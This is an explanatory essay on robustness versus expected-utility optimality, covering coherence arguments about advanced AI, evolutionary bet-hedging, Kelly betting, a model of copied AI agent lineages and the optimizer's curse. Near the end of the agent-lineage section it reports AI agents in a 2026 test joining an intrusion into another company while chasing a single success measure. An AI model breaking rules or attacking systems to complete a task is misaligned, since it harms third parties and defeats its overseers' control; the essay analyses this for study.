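# Robustness versus Optimality: Does Selection Favor Hedged Heuristics over Unified Maximizers?

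## What optimality, robustness and coherence mean, and what is in dispute

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will bring about. An agent is anything that takes one course over others, such as a person, a firm, a computer program, or a plant whose seeds germinate this spring or next. The standard answer, which mathematicians and economists worked out in the 1940s and 1950s, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is, and the expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability under that act. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that chooses as if it maximized this sum using one probability distribution and one utility function, even if it never does the calculation.

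An act that is optimal in this sense can be ruinous if the probabilities used to choose it are wrong, and agents rarely know the true ones. Robustness is acceptable performance despite errors in the agent's model, shocks, or changed conditions. An engineer who uses twice the steel that the load calculation requires makes a bridge more robust, but if the calculation was right, half the steel was unnecessary.

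One argument about advanced AI holds that training and competition push capable systems toward maximizing a single, consistent utility function. If so, we can predict before anyone builds such systems that they will pursue their goals hard and waste little. The counterargument is that training and competition reward whatever survives inaccurate models and bad luck, and that hedges, spare capacity, caution and rules of thumb often survive better than a plan that is optimal in theory.

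### Narrow and Hedged

Suppose an agent has two models, A and B, each describing how the world will respond to its actions. It thinks A is 80% likely, and it can choose one of two options, Narrow or Hedged. Narrow does very well if A is true and badly if B is, while Hedged does fairly well either way. For now, the payoffs are utilities.

| | Payoff if A is true | Payoff if B is true | Expected payoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
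|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 120 | 5 | 97 | 5 | 65 |
| Hedged | 80 | 70 | 78 | 70 | 40 |

Narrow has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 5 = 97, and Hedged has one of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78. An agent that maximizes expected payoff therefore chooses Narrow.

Other rules favor Hedged. Under maxmin, the agent compares only the worst payoff of each option and picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. That is Hedged, at 70 against 5, and the 80% plays no part. Under minimax regret, the agent calculates how far each option falls short of the best available choice in each case, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Hedged gives up 40 if A is true and Narrow gives up 65 if B is true, so the agent again picks Hedged.

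Under minimax regret, unlike the other two rules, adding a third option can reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose the new option is a gamble that pays 170 under A and nothing under B. The best choice under A is now worth 170, so Hedged's regret there rises to 90. Narrow's largest regret stays at 65, and the gamble's is 70. Minimax regret now favors Narrow, although the payoffs of Narrow and Hedged have not changed.

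An observer can conclude little from seeing an agent choose Hedged. If the agent gives model A probability p, Narrow is worth 5 + 115p and Hedged 70 + 10p, and the two are equal at p = 65/105, or about 62%. A maximizer of expected payoff who thought A less likely than that would also choose Hedged. A maximizer who accepted the 80% could choose it too, if the payoffs were sums of money and each further unit was worth less than the last. With utility equal to the logarithm of the payoff, for example, Narrow is worth as much as a sure 64 and Hedged as much as a sure 78. These values are geometric means, which determine long-run growth when results multiply.

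More observations help distinguish these agents. As evidence for A accumulates, the agent that goes by expected payoff switches to Narrow once p passes 62%, the one with logarithmic utility switches at about 87%, and the maxmin agent never does. But the observer has to know what the agent believes at each point, which is usually in doubt. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that without further assumptions nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behavior alone, because many pairings of the two fit the same behavior.

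### Four things a strategy may have to survive

"Robust" means little until one specifies what the agent is robust to. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, distinguished three kinds of uncertainty, and Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, defines them clearly. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes under a single, fully specified probability distribution. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which distribution in a set is the right one, assuming the set contains it. Model misspecification is the possibility that the right distribution lies outside the set. A fourth hazard is an adversary, who reacts to what the agent does.

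Under pure risk, the agent knows the 80% in the example is accurate, as when drawing balls from an urn with known contents. It may still lose, but the case for expected utility is strongest when the odds are known.

Under ambiguity, the 80% is a guess or an estimate. Economists often estimate a model from data and then treat the estimates as the truth when they work out the best decision. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, blame this habit for disappointment after the decision. A 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows how people react to missing odds. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices, because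 the first implies that red is more likely than black, while the second implies the opposite, since yellow is included in both bets.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's rule of maxmin expected utility does fit. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected utility under the distribution least favorable to it, and takes the option with the highest result. If the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, red is worth 1/3 and black 0 in the worst case, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility when the set contains a single distribution, and the same as the maxmin of the table above when it contains every distribution. In between, the choice depends on how wide the set is, so an agent averse to ambiguity won't always hedge. An agent that puts the probability of model A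 somewhere between 70% and 90% still takes Narrow (85.5 against 77 at the low end), while one that allows anything from 50% to 90% takes Hedged (75 against 62.5).

A softer version lets the agent consider any distribution but charges for implausible ones. Multiplier preferences, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics from control theory, value an option at

V = min over p of [ expected utility under p + λ × R(p, q) ],

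where q is the reference distribution, R measures how far p is from q (it is the relative entropy, zero when the two coincide), and λ sets the price of moving away. A low λ means little trust in q. With the 80% as reference and λ = 100, Narrow is worth about 84 and Hedged 78, so Narrow wins. With λ = 50, Narrow drops to about 69 while Hedged barely moves, because it has so little to lose from a shift toward model B.

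Misspecification is harder to deal with, because if the truth is some model C that the agent never wrote down, under which Narrow is a disaster, shifting weight between A and B does nothing about it. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2023) separate two doubts that earlier work ran together: doubt about how much weight each model deserves, and doubt about whether any of the models describes its own outcomes correctly. The calculation with λ above deals only with the first. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) handle the second by letting the agent consider distributions that none of its models generates, with a penalty that grows with their distance from the nearest of those models. They call these extra distributions a "protective belt".

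When relative entropy is the measure of distance, this protection against model error doesn't cover events that all the agent's models rule out, because any distribution that gives such an event positive probability carries an infinite penalty. The agent can allow for more kinds of error, but Hansen and Marinacci warn that allowing for too many may leave it with little of value to say about its decision. This leaves a role for crude precautions such as spare capacity, which an agent can adopt without listing what might go wrong.

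Suppose the adversary is a rival who profits from the agent's losses, can see which option it took, and can bring about B. The 20% chance of B no longer applies, because it didn't account for a rival's plans. Narrow now yields 5 and Hedged yields 70. An ordinary maximizer who foresaw the rival's move would also choose Hedged, since expecting the worst case is good forecasting when someone is trying to bring it about. This is why worst-case reasoning can look sensible in a war even if it looks paranoid when applied to the weather.

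### Coherence, and the pressure toward it

An agent is coherent if its choices are consistent enough for an observer to describe them as expected-utility maximization. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it maximized the expectation of some utility function when its preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). Its preferences do not run in circles (transitivity). Small enough changes in probability do not reverse them (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order (independence). In 1954 Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from the agent's choices as well. People who make the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem violate one of Savage's axioms, so they are incoherent by this standard,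 as are agents that follow maxmin expected utility in that problem.

The usual argument for expecting real agents to be coherent is that incoherence leads to losses. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It will pay a little to swap its apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and a little more to get back to an apple, so it ends up with the same fruit and less money. Such a sequence is called a money pump. Levine concludes that competition may, over time, select for agents that people can model well as maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way. Katja Grace makes the point more carefully in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argues that incoherence wastes things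 the agent values, which creates a force toward coherence. The agent can reform itself, its makers or a selection process can improve it, or rivals can outcompete it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that the theorems people cite for the strong version of this argument do not support it, because none of them shows that every agent who is not an expected-utility maximizer pursues dominated strategies, which leave the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.

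Grace was answering a different objection, pressed by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that any behavior maximizes some utility function. A creature that twitches on the floor is coherent if it wants that exact series of twitches. Grace replies that an agent has internal workings as well as behavior. If the creature wants other things, and those wants conflict, it has reason to change, even if an observer could describe its twitching as coherent. She also thinks that a reformed agent would usually end up close to where it began but less conflicted, and so more effective at pursuing its goals. She says that nobody knows how strong the force toward coherence is, and points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. The AI Impacts page, of which she is the main author, gives a demanding list of requirements for self-reform: the agent must detect the inconsistency, stand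 to lose enough from it to care, take the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences.

Thornley's objection concerns completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, and may still be unable to after the salary in medicine goes up by a dollar. This preference gap differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would choose medicine once it paid a dollar more. An agent with such gaps is not an expected-utility maximizer. It might make a bad sequence of trades, but Thornley shows that it can avoid this by never choosing an option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, this policy never requires it to act against its preferences. Thornley was responding to several texts, including Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent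 utilities*. He accepts that circular preferences expose an agent to loss.

A weaker form of Grace's claim still holds. There is pressure against inconsistencies that cause actual losses, such as the fruit cycle. It does not follow that there is pressure to fill every gap in preference or to settle on one probability for every event. An agent that takes Hedged because it distrusts the 80% has not gone through any such cycle.

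### Where the views part

On one view, selection favors hedges and simple rules, because models are always wrong somewhere and some mistakes are irreversible. On a rival view, selection favors efficiency, because every hedge gives up some return and competitors that don't hedge gain an advantage. The example supports each view under different conditions. Suppose the agents choose a hundred times, and A or B is drawn afresh each time with the stated probabilities. Narrow's errors then average out, so it earns about 9,700 in total while Hedged earns about 7,800, and Hedged will almost never finish ahead. Now suppose a single draw, with the same probabilities and payoffs, settles A or B for the whole run. If Narrow is wrong, it is now wrong every time. There is a 20% chance that it earns only 500 while Hedged earns 7,000, and if an agent needs 2,000 to stay in business, Narrow fails.

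A third view is that the dispute is largely verbal because the hedger is a maximizer with less confidence in model A, or with a utility function that gives losses more weight. "Robust" and "optimal" would then describe the same policy. The 62% threshold supports this view, but Ellsberg's urn is evidence against it, at least for anyone who wants a single probability distribution over the colors of the balls.

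Four cruxes separate these positions:

- Does describing robust behavior as expected-utility maximization predict anything about what the agent will do next, or does it only relabel what the agent has already done?
- Can someone exploit an agent with robust preferences through a sequence of choices, and would anyone in practice be in a position to do it?
- Do natural selection, markets and machine-learning training in fact produce hedgers or maximizers, given how often models fail and how final the failures are?
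- Is a robust agent safer for the people around it, or does it gather power and options as one more hedge?

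## When natural selection favors hedging over the highest expected payoff

Over a hundred separate choices, Narrow earns more than Hedged because payoffs add up and Narrow's bad results are too few to matter much. In reproduction, however, growth multiplies across generations. A population that doubles in one generation and triples in the next has grown sixfold, and one that falls to zero stays there even if conditions improve. The option with the highest expected payoff can therefore be the one that dies out, which is the main reason biologists expect natural selection to produce hedgers.

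### Why growth follows the geometric mean

A lineage is an ancestor together with all its descendants. If it starts with N₀ members and its size changes by the factor z₁ in the first generation, z₂ in the second and so on, then after T generations its size is

N_T = N₀ × z₁ × z₂ × … × z_T.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by T gives

(1/T) × log(N_T / N₀) = (log z₁ + log z₂ + … + log z_T) / T.

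The right-hand side is an average, so if each generation's factor is an independent draw from the same distribution, it approaches the expected value of log z by the law of large numbers. In the long run, the lineage therefore grows by a factor of about e^E[log z] per generation, which is the geometric mean of the possible factors. An agent with logarithmic utility would rank the options in the same order, but we don't have to assume that organisms have such a utility function, because the logarithm comes from multiplying the factors across generations.

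Suppose the payoffs for Narrow and Hedged are the number of seeds a plant leaves, and one seed in 70 becomes a plant the next year. Each year is an A year with probability 80% and a B year otherwise, and every plant has the same weather. A Narrow plant leaves 97 seeds on average, which suggests growth of 39% a year. But the geometric mean is 120^0.8 × 5^0.2, or about 64, which is less than the 70 seeds a plant needs to replace itself. The Narrow lineage therefore shrinks by about 9% a year. For Hedged, the geometric mean is 80^0.8 × 70^0.2, or about 78, so the lineage grows by about 11% a year.

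The expected size of the Narrow lineage rises by 39% a year, so after a century it is more than a hundred trillion times the starting size. But nearly all of that expected size comes from very unlikely centuries with hardly any B years. In a typical century, with 20 B years, the lineage falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size.

### Cohen's seeds and Kelly's bets

In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen used this reasoning to explain why some desert plant seeds stay dormant when they could germinate. In a simple version of his model, half the years are good. A seed that germinates in a good year leaves four seeds, and one that germinates in a bad year leaves none. All dormant seeds survive to the next year, and no seed can detect which kind of year is coming.

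If a share g of the seeds germinates, the number of seeds is multiplied by 1 − g + 4g = 1 + 3g in a good year and by 1 − g in a bad one. Each kind of year comes half the time, so the long-run growth factor per year is the square root of (1 + 3g)(1 − g). That product equals 1 + 2g − 3g², which is highest when g is one third.

| Share germinating | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Average factor | Long-run growth factor |
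|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One third | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The average yearly growth factor keeps rising until every seed germinates, but long-run growth peaks at about 15% a year and then falls. When two thirds of the seeds germinate, the lineage grows no faster than if every seed stayed dormant. A lineage whose seeds all germinate has one chance in 1,024 of lasting ten years. If it lasts, it will have grown about a millionfold, and this rare outcome is why its expected size doubles every year even though its most likely size after a few years is zero.

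More generally, if good years come with probability p and a germinated seed then leaves y seeds, the best share to germinate is

g = p − (1 − p) / (y − 1),

or nothing at all when this is negative. Gamblers know the same formula as Kelly's rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. Someone who can bet repeatedly at odds of b to 1, and who wins each bet with probability p, makes their wealth grow fastest by staking the share p − (1 − p)/b each time. A germinating seed is a stake that the plant loses in a bad year and gets back with three more in a good one, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the rule again gives one third.

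Betting more than Kelly's rule allows can ruin someone even when every bet is favorable. On an even-money bet that wins 80% of the time, the rule is to stake 60% of one's wealth, which then grows by about 21% a round. Staking 95% raises average wealth much faster, but the geometric mean of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is below one, so over the long run the bettor's wealth shrinks by about 6% a round.

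A gambler can still reject the rule. Someone who values every dollar equally maximizes expected wealth by staking everything each time, accepting near-certain ruin for a tiny chance of a fortune. The mathematics of growth doesn't show that this is an error. The argument for the rule is stronger for lineages. Everything alive today descends from lineages that survived, and when all members of a lineage face the same bad years, very few lineages that stake everything survive.

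### Conservative and diversified hedging

*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways a lineage can lower its variation, conservative and diversified bet-hedging. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual does moderately well across a range of conditions, as each Hedged plant does. In diversified bet-hedging, individuals differ so that the same conditions do not ruin all of them at once, as when some seeds germinate and others wait. *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a case of diversified bet-hedging in which a population of genetically identical cells splits reversibly into mobile and non-mobile cells.

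A lineage often grows faster in the long run by diversifying than by having every plant play safe. Suppose a share x of the lineage takes Narrow and the rest take Hedged. The average plant then leaves 80 + 40x seeds in an A year and 70 − 65x in a B year. The geometric mean is highest when x is 6/13, or about 46%, where it reaches about 82, compared with 78 if every plant takes Hedged. The mixture also has a higher average. Haaland and colleagues note that in earlier models with two kinds of environment, a generalist never outperformed a lineage that produced specialists for each in the right proportions.

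A trait counts as bet-hedging only if it lowers the average number of offspring while raising the geometric mean, so caution alone is not evidence of it. A small bird in winter, for example, has to be light enough to escape predators by day and fat enough to survive the night. If it stores extra fat because the temperature varies, this may simply give it the best average chance of survival, which Haaland and colleagues call insurance. In their model, fitness falls more steeply on one side of the best trait value than on the other. Insurance moves the trait away from the steep side, and conservative bet-hedging moves it a little further. They also cite earlier theory that small fluctuations favor individuals that closely resemble one another, and that more variety becomes advantageous only when the fluctuations are large compared with the range of conditions one type can tolerate.

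Hedging in one trait can also allow more risk in another. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* models plants whose seeds do better by germinating early in the season in some years, but fail if they do so in others. If the favorable years are likely enough, always germinating early has the highest average payoff, but without dormancy a lineage that does this cannot persist once an unfavorable year occurs. When more seeds stay dormant from year to year, the best strategy is for a larger share of the germinating seeds to germinate early. Germination timing alone would therefore make the plant's strategy look riskier than it is, because the dormant seeds protect the lineage against bad years.

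### Shared risk and individual risk

This depends on bad luck striking the whole lineage together. Suppose each of Cohen's seeds lands in a spot with its own weather, good or bad with equal probability. In a large population, almost exactly half the germinating seeds then succeed every year, and the number of seeds grows by a steady factor of 1 + g. Growth is fastest when all the seeds germinate, which doubles the population each year. The arithmetic mean determines growth here because, by the law of large numbers, luck averages out within each generation.

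*Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) reviews this result in terms of utility. To promote its lineage's growth, an organism should have logarithmic utility for risks that everyone shares and linear utility for risks that are independent across individuals. The same animal could then refuse a gamble on the weather but accept one with identical odds on finding food under a particular stone.

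Their main contribution concerns populations whose members differ. Suppose everyone chooses between one offspring for sure and a gamble that gives all who take it an average of 4 offspring in good generations and 0.25 in bad ones, which are equally common. If everyone takes the sure option, the population stays the same size. If everyone gambles, it doesn't grow in the long run either, because the geometric mean of 4 and 0.25 is 1. But if half the population gambles, its size is multiplied by 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, and the geometric mean is 1.25. If everyone has the same attitude to risk and nobody randomizes, the population can't achieve this because all its members make the same choice.

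Whether a risk is shared depends on how far the lineage has spread. A drought is a shared risk for a plant confined to one valley. If its seeds scatter across hundreds of valleys with independent weather, a drought in one valley is close to an individual risk, and keeping some seeds dormant helps the lineage much less. Dispersal can therefore replace dormancy, and a hedge that is essential in one population may be wasteful in another of the same species.

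### Evidence from fungi and bacteria

An experiment can test Cohen's model. If selection follows the geometric mean, dormancy should rise in proportion to the frequency of bad years. In the formula above, for example, the dormant share is (1 − p) multiplied by y/(y − 1), and the second factor does not depend on how often bad years occur. If selection follows the arithmetic mean, there should be no dormancy as long as bad years are less likely than good ones.

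Graham, Smith and Simons (2014), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*, tested the two predictions against each other in a fungus whose spores can lie dormant. They exposed 12 genetic lineages and 88 independently evolving samples to five regimes that differed in the frequency of unpredictable bad years. They report that the final share of dormant spores was proportional to that frequency, rising in some samples and falling in others depending on where they had started. The declines make it harder to explain the result as a general advantage of dormancy in the laboratory. Because the experimenters imposed the bad years, the study shows what selection produces when a risk is shared and unpredictable, but not how often those conditions occur in nature.

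*Experimental evolution of bet hedging* (Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues, 2009) reports an earlier experiment that tested whether hedging could evolve in bacteria that lacked it. The researchers grew 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* for 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken broth. At the end of each round, they discarded the colony type that had founded it, however well it had grown, and started the next round from a single colony of a new type. At first, each new type arose by mutation. But in two of the 12 lines, a genotype appeared that switched at random between two colony types. Because it always produced some cells of the other type, it could survive the exclusion rule without another mutation, and it persisted for the remaining seven rounds. No switching genotype appeared in the control lines, which the researchers always continued from the ancestral colony type.

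Beaumont and colleagues then tested whether the switching explained this persistence. When they repeated the regime with one of the switching genotypes but ignored the variants it produced, new genotypes drove it to extinction every time. They also sequenced this genotype and found that it differed from the original ancestor by nine mutations. The last mutation was enough to cause switching when added to the genotype's immediate predecessor, and reversing the mutation stopped the switching. Switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts when they restarted evolution from that predecessor, compared with none of 138 from the original ancestor.

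The details of the experiment limit what one can infer from it. The final mutation also made the bacterium grow faster than its immediate predecessor, which is enough to explain how the switcher first became common, though hedging explains why it lasted. The switcher could last only because each round began from a single colony. Otherwise, Beaumont and colleagues say, faster-growing bacteria that did not switch would have eliminated it. The exclusion rule is also more like an adversary that removes whatever is common than like weather. Beaumont and colleagues compare it to an immune system attacking an infection.

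### When selection favors gamblers and specialists

Selection can also favor the riskier option. In the simulations in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019), individuals choose between a constant patch that pays 1.8 and a variable patch that pays 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, an average of 2. Which patch selection favors depends on how many such choices an individual makes before it reproduces, because payoffs add up within a lifetime and multiply only between lifetimes. The paper's formula for a lineage whose members all have the same luck gives the following long-run values per choice.

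| Choices per lifetime | Variable patch | Constant patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.8 |

With one choice per lifetime, the variable patch does far worse than the constant patch. With five choices it does almost as well, and with ten it does better. In the simulations, willingness to take risks evolved when individuals made many choices before selection acted, or when one individual's luck was largely independent of another's. Foraging often meets both conditions, since an animal looks for food many times in its life and its success usually doesn't depend on whether others succeed. Timing a single breeding season meets neither condition, because the animal chooses only once and its luck is largely shared with others.

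In the table, the variable patch has the higher average, but selection can favor variation even without that advantage when each extra unit of a resource brings a larger benefit than the last. If a bird needs ten units of food to survive the night, a patch that always offers eight is fatal, while one that is equally likely to offer four or twelve gives it an even chance. The bird should gamble, although both patches average eight units. Haaland and colleagues point out that hedging across generations can work against such gambling. If the whole lineage would win or lose together, a genotype may last longer by avoiding the gamble, even where gambling gives each individual higher average fitness.

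Bet-hedging has no advantage in a constant environment, because the geometric and arithmetic means are then equal. If every year is good, Cohen's fully germinating plants multiply by four each year and the hedgers by two, so after starting in equal numbers, the full germinators outnumber the hedgers 1,024 to one after ten years. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* describes the same tradeoff for microbes that usually live in benign conditions and occasionally meet harsh ones. While conditions stay benign, a population with a single type suited to them is fitter than a mixed one. Hedging can also give way to specialization when conditions change too often within an organism's lifetime, according to *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems*.

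The order of good and bad years also matters. Libby and Ratcliff (2019), in *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging*, start from the fact that many hedging strategies reduce fitness at first and bring benefits only later. If seeds compete for limited ground, a run of good years lets lineages whose seeds all germinate at once crowd out hedgers. In a small population, the hedgers may die out before the first bad year, leaving no lineage protected against it. The long-run growth rate therefore applies only to lineages that survive that long.

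### A lineage of copied AI agents

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply this mathematics to AI agents that people copy or discard according to what they do. Their lineage consists of a model's running copies or its successive versions. Each copy must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct, for example when someone asks an assistant to send a document that it perhaps should withhold. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies, and the others leave none. This represents a training process that carries successful runs forward, a customer who gives the next job to the copy that completed the last one, and a platform that shuts off copies that break a rule.

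Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but if all copies do so, the lineage ends the first time the environment rewards conduct, on average in the fifth generation. If a share f chooses the task, the lineage grows by a factor of mf or m(1 − f), and its expected log growth is

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f).

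This is highest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage splits its copies 80/20, matching the frequencies of the rewards. Each copy earns the reward only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a copy that always chooses the task. If m is 2, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 or 0.4 in each generation, the same factors as for the bettor who stakes 60% at even odds.

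Brennan and colleagues also calculate what other splits cost. If the environment rewards the task with probability p, the loss in log growth per generation is

D(p‖f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, which also sets the penalty in multiplier preferences. Here it measures how far the lineage's behavior lies from the frequencies in its environment. With p at 80%, a lineage that chooses the task 90% of the time has a loss of about 0.044 per generation, and after a hundred generations it is about 1% as large as the best lineage. Choosing the task 70% of the time gives a smaller loss, about 0.026. At 99% the lineage falls about 35% further behind in every generation, and at 100% the loss is infinite.

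The exact match between behavior and reward frequencies depends on strong assumptions. Which action is rewarded is drawn independently each generation, with fixed probabilities that the copies' behavior doesn't affect. The same action is rewarded for all copies, and a copy that chooses wrongly leaves no offspring. The lineage is also assumed to be so large that exactly the intended share of copies takes each action. Real lineages are finite, so this last assumption leaves out some risk of extinction. If ten copies each choose the task independently with probability 80%, all ten will choose it about 11% of the time. Because the task goes unrewarded in 20% of generations, such a lineage would have about a one-in-fifty chance of dying out each generation, even though it followed the optimal policy.

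Brennan and colleagues relax their assumptions of shared risk and total failure. If the rewarded action is the same for all copies only half the time, and is drawn separately for each copy otherwise, the best share of copies choosing the task rises from 80% to about 88%. If it is the same only a tenth of the time, the best share is about 97%, and if it is never shared, every copy should choose the task. A milder penalty has a similar effect. If a copy that breaks a rule still leaves a tenth as many copies as a successful one, the best share is about 89%. If it leaves a fifth or more, the lineage grows fastest by always choosing the task, even though breaking the rule can still eliminate 80% of a copy's successors.

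Whether selection favors hedging in AI systems depends in large part on how people select them. A platform rule that applies to every copy creates shared risk, whereas separate judgments by many users create individual risk and push the lineage toward whatever action succeeds most often. A closed test environment in which an automatic scorer rewards only finished tasks is constant, so the specialist that always chooses the task grows fastest there. If people then deploy that lineage where conduct sometimes matters, the first occasion when it matters eliminates the lineage. Brennan and colleagues suggest interpreting an incident from the summer of 2026 this way. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an intrusion into the company Hugging Face during a test that gave them a single measure of success. Brennan and colleagues say that the observations do not establish how the agents acquired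 their behavior, so the incident only illustrates the model.

### Which unit does the maximizing

Someone who expects selection to produce maximizers can accept nearly all of this. They can reply that the seeds, the fungus and the 80/20 lineage are consistent with selection for optimality, because in each case the successful lineage has the highest expected log growth available to it. On this view, observers who see a failure to maximize are looking at the wrong unit. Brennan and colleagues interpret their own result in much the same way, saying that the best policy for a single copy and the best policy for the lineage both come from optimization, with different objectives.

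The reply also applies to individual members if their success is measured in the right way. Heller and Nehama mention a long-standing alternative to log utility, in which each individual maximizes its expected share of the next generation instead of its number of offspring. In Cohen's model with a third of the seeds germinating, the population doubles in a good year and shrinks to two thirds in a bad one. A germinating seed leaves four seeds in a good year, which is twice that year's average, and none in a bad one, so its expected relative success is ½ × 2 = 1. A dormant seed counts for half the average in a good year and one and a half times the average in a bad one, so its expected relative success is also 1. Neither choice is better, so each seed is maximizing its expected relative success whether it germinates or not. But the value of an outcome to a seed now depends on what all the other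 seeds have done, so a seed is still quite different from an agent with fixed goals of its own.

A whole population can look even more like a unified reasoner, even though no copy in it has learned anything or holds a belief about the odds. Brennan and colleagues consider many lineages, each with its own fixed split between task and conduct. As the better-matched lineages grow, the population's average behavior changes exactly as a Bayesian learner's estimate would, with the initial mix of lineages as the prior. If all splits are equally common at the start and the environment rewards the task in eight of the first ten generations, the average share choosing the task becomes (1 + 8)/(2 + 10), or 75%.

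A population can grow as fast as possible even when most of its members do not maximize expected utility. In the population that Heller and Nehama identify as optimal, attitudes to risk vary widely. Offered the gamble on four or a quarter of an offspring, the most cautious member would accept a sure 0.47 instead, and the boldest would want 2.125. Apart from these two extremes, no member's preferences fit any expected-utility function. Defenders of the maximizer view can reply that this makes little difference to growth. In Heller and Nehama's simulations, a simple mixture of ordinary expected-utility maximizers, with risk aversion spread evenly between none and twice that of logarithmic utility, reached 99.85% of the best possible growth, so selection would barely distinguish the two populations. Whether or not calling a lineage a maximizer adds anything to a description of its behavior,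 the fact that it maximizes its growth does not show that a particular seed, animal or copy within it is a maximizer too.

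## When simple rules outperform optimized models

In Cohen's model, desert plants hedge against weather whose exact odds are given. Most agents have to estimate the odds and the payoffs. Even an agent that doesn't mind variance tends to choose an overestimated option if it picks the one with the highest estimate. Rules that ignore most of the evidence make fewer errors of this kind, and in some well-known tests they have matched or beaten optimizing methods.

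### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten projects are each worth exactly 100, and an analyst's estimate of each is off by a random, normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the ten estimates will be too high by about 1.54 on average, so an analyst who picks that project expects about 101.54 and gets 100. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It grows with the number of options the analyst compares.

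| Options compared | Average overestimate of the apparent best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The analyst is disappointed but loses nothing, because the other nine projects were no better. The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart and the choice matters more. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting an error in their original simulations, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the values are equal, the average disappointment is 0.85. When neighboring options are one unit of noise apart, it is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. At three units, it is 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time.

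It does more damage when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the true values of a large group of options vary around zero with a standard deviation of one. Option X has an estimate of 2 with a typical error of 0.5, and option Y has an estimate of 3 with a typical error of 2. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning what the agent believed about such options beforehand. If everything is normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

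m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m),

where m is the average of the group, τ is the spread of true values and σ is the typical error. X keeps four fifths of its estimate and falls to 1.6. Y keeps one fifth and falls to 0.6, so X is the better choice.

An agent that makes this correction with the right prior is not disappointed on average. The curse is therefore an objection to maximizing with raw estimates, not to maximizing expected utility itself. But the correction needs good values for m, τ and σ, and an agent with a misspecified model may not have them.

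### Bias and variance

A similar problem arises in prediction, where a method chooses the model that best fits a sample. Imagine drawing many samples and fitting the method to each. Its average squared error on a new case is then

(true value − average prediction)² + variance of the predictions + noise in the new case.

The first term is the square of the bias, the error that remains after averaging the predictions over many samples. The variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. No method can remove the noise. A flexible method usually has low bias but high variance, because it fits chance patterns in the sample, while a rigid rule has more bias and less variance.

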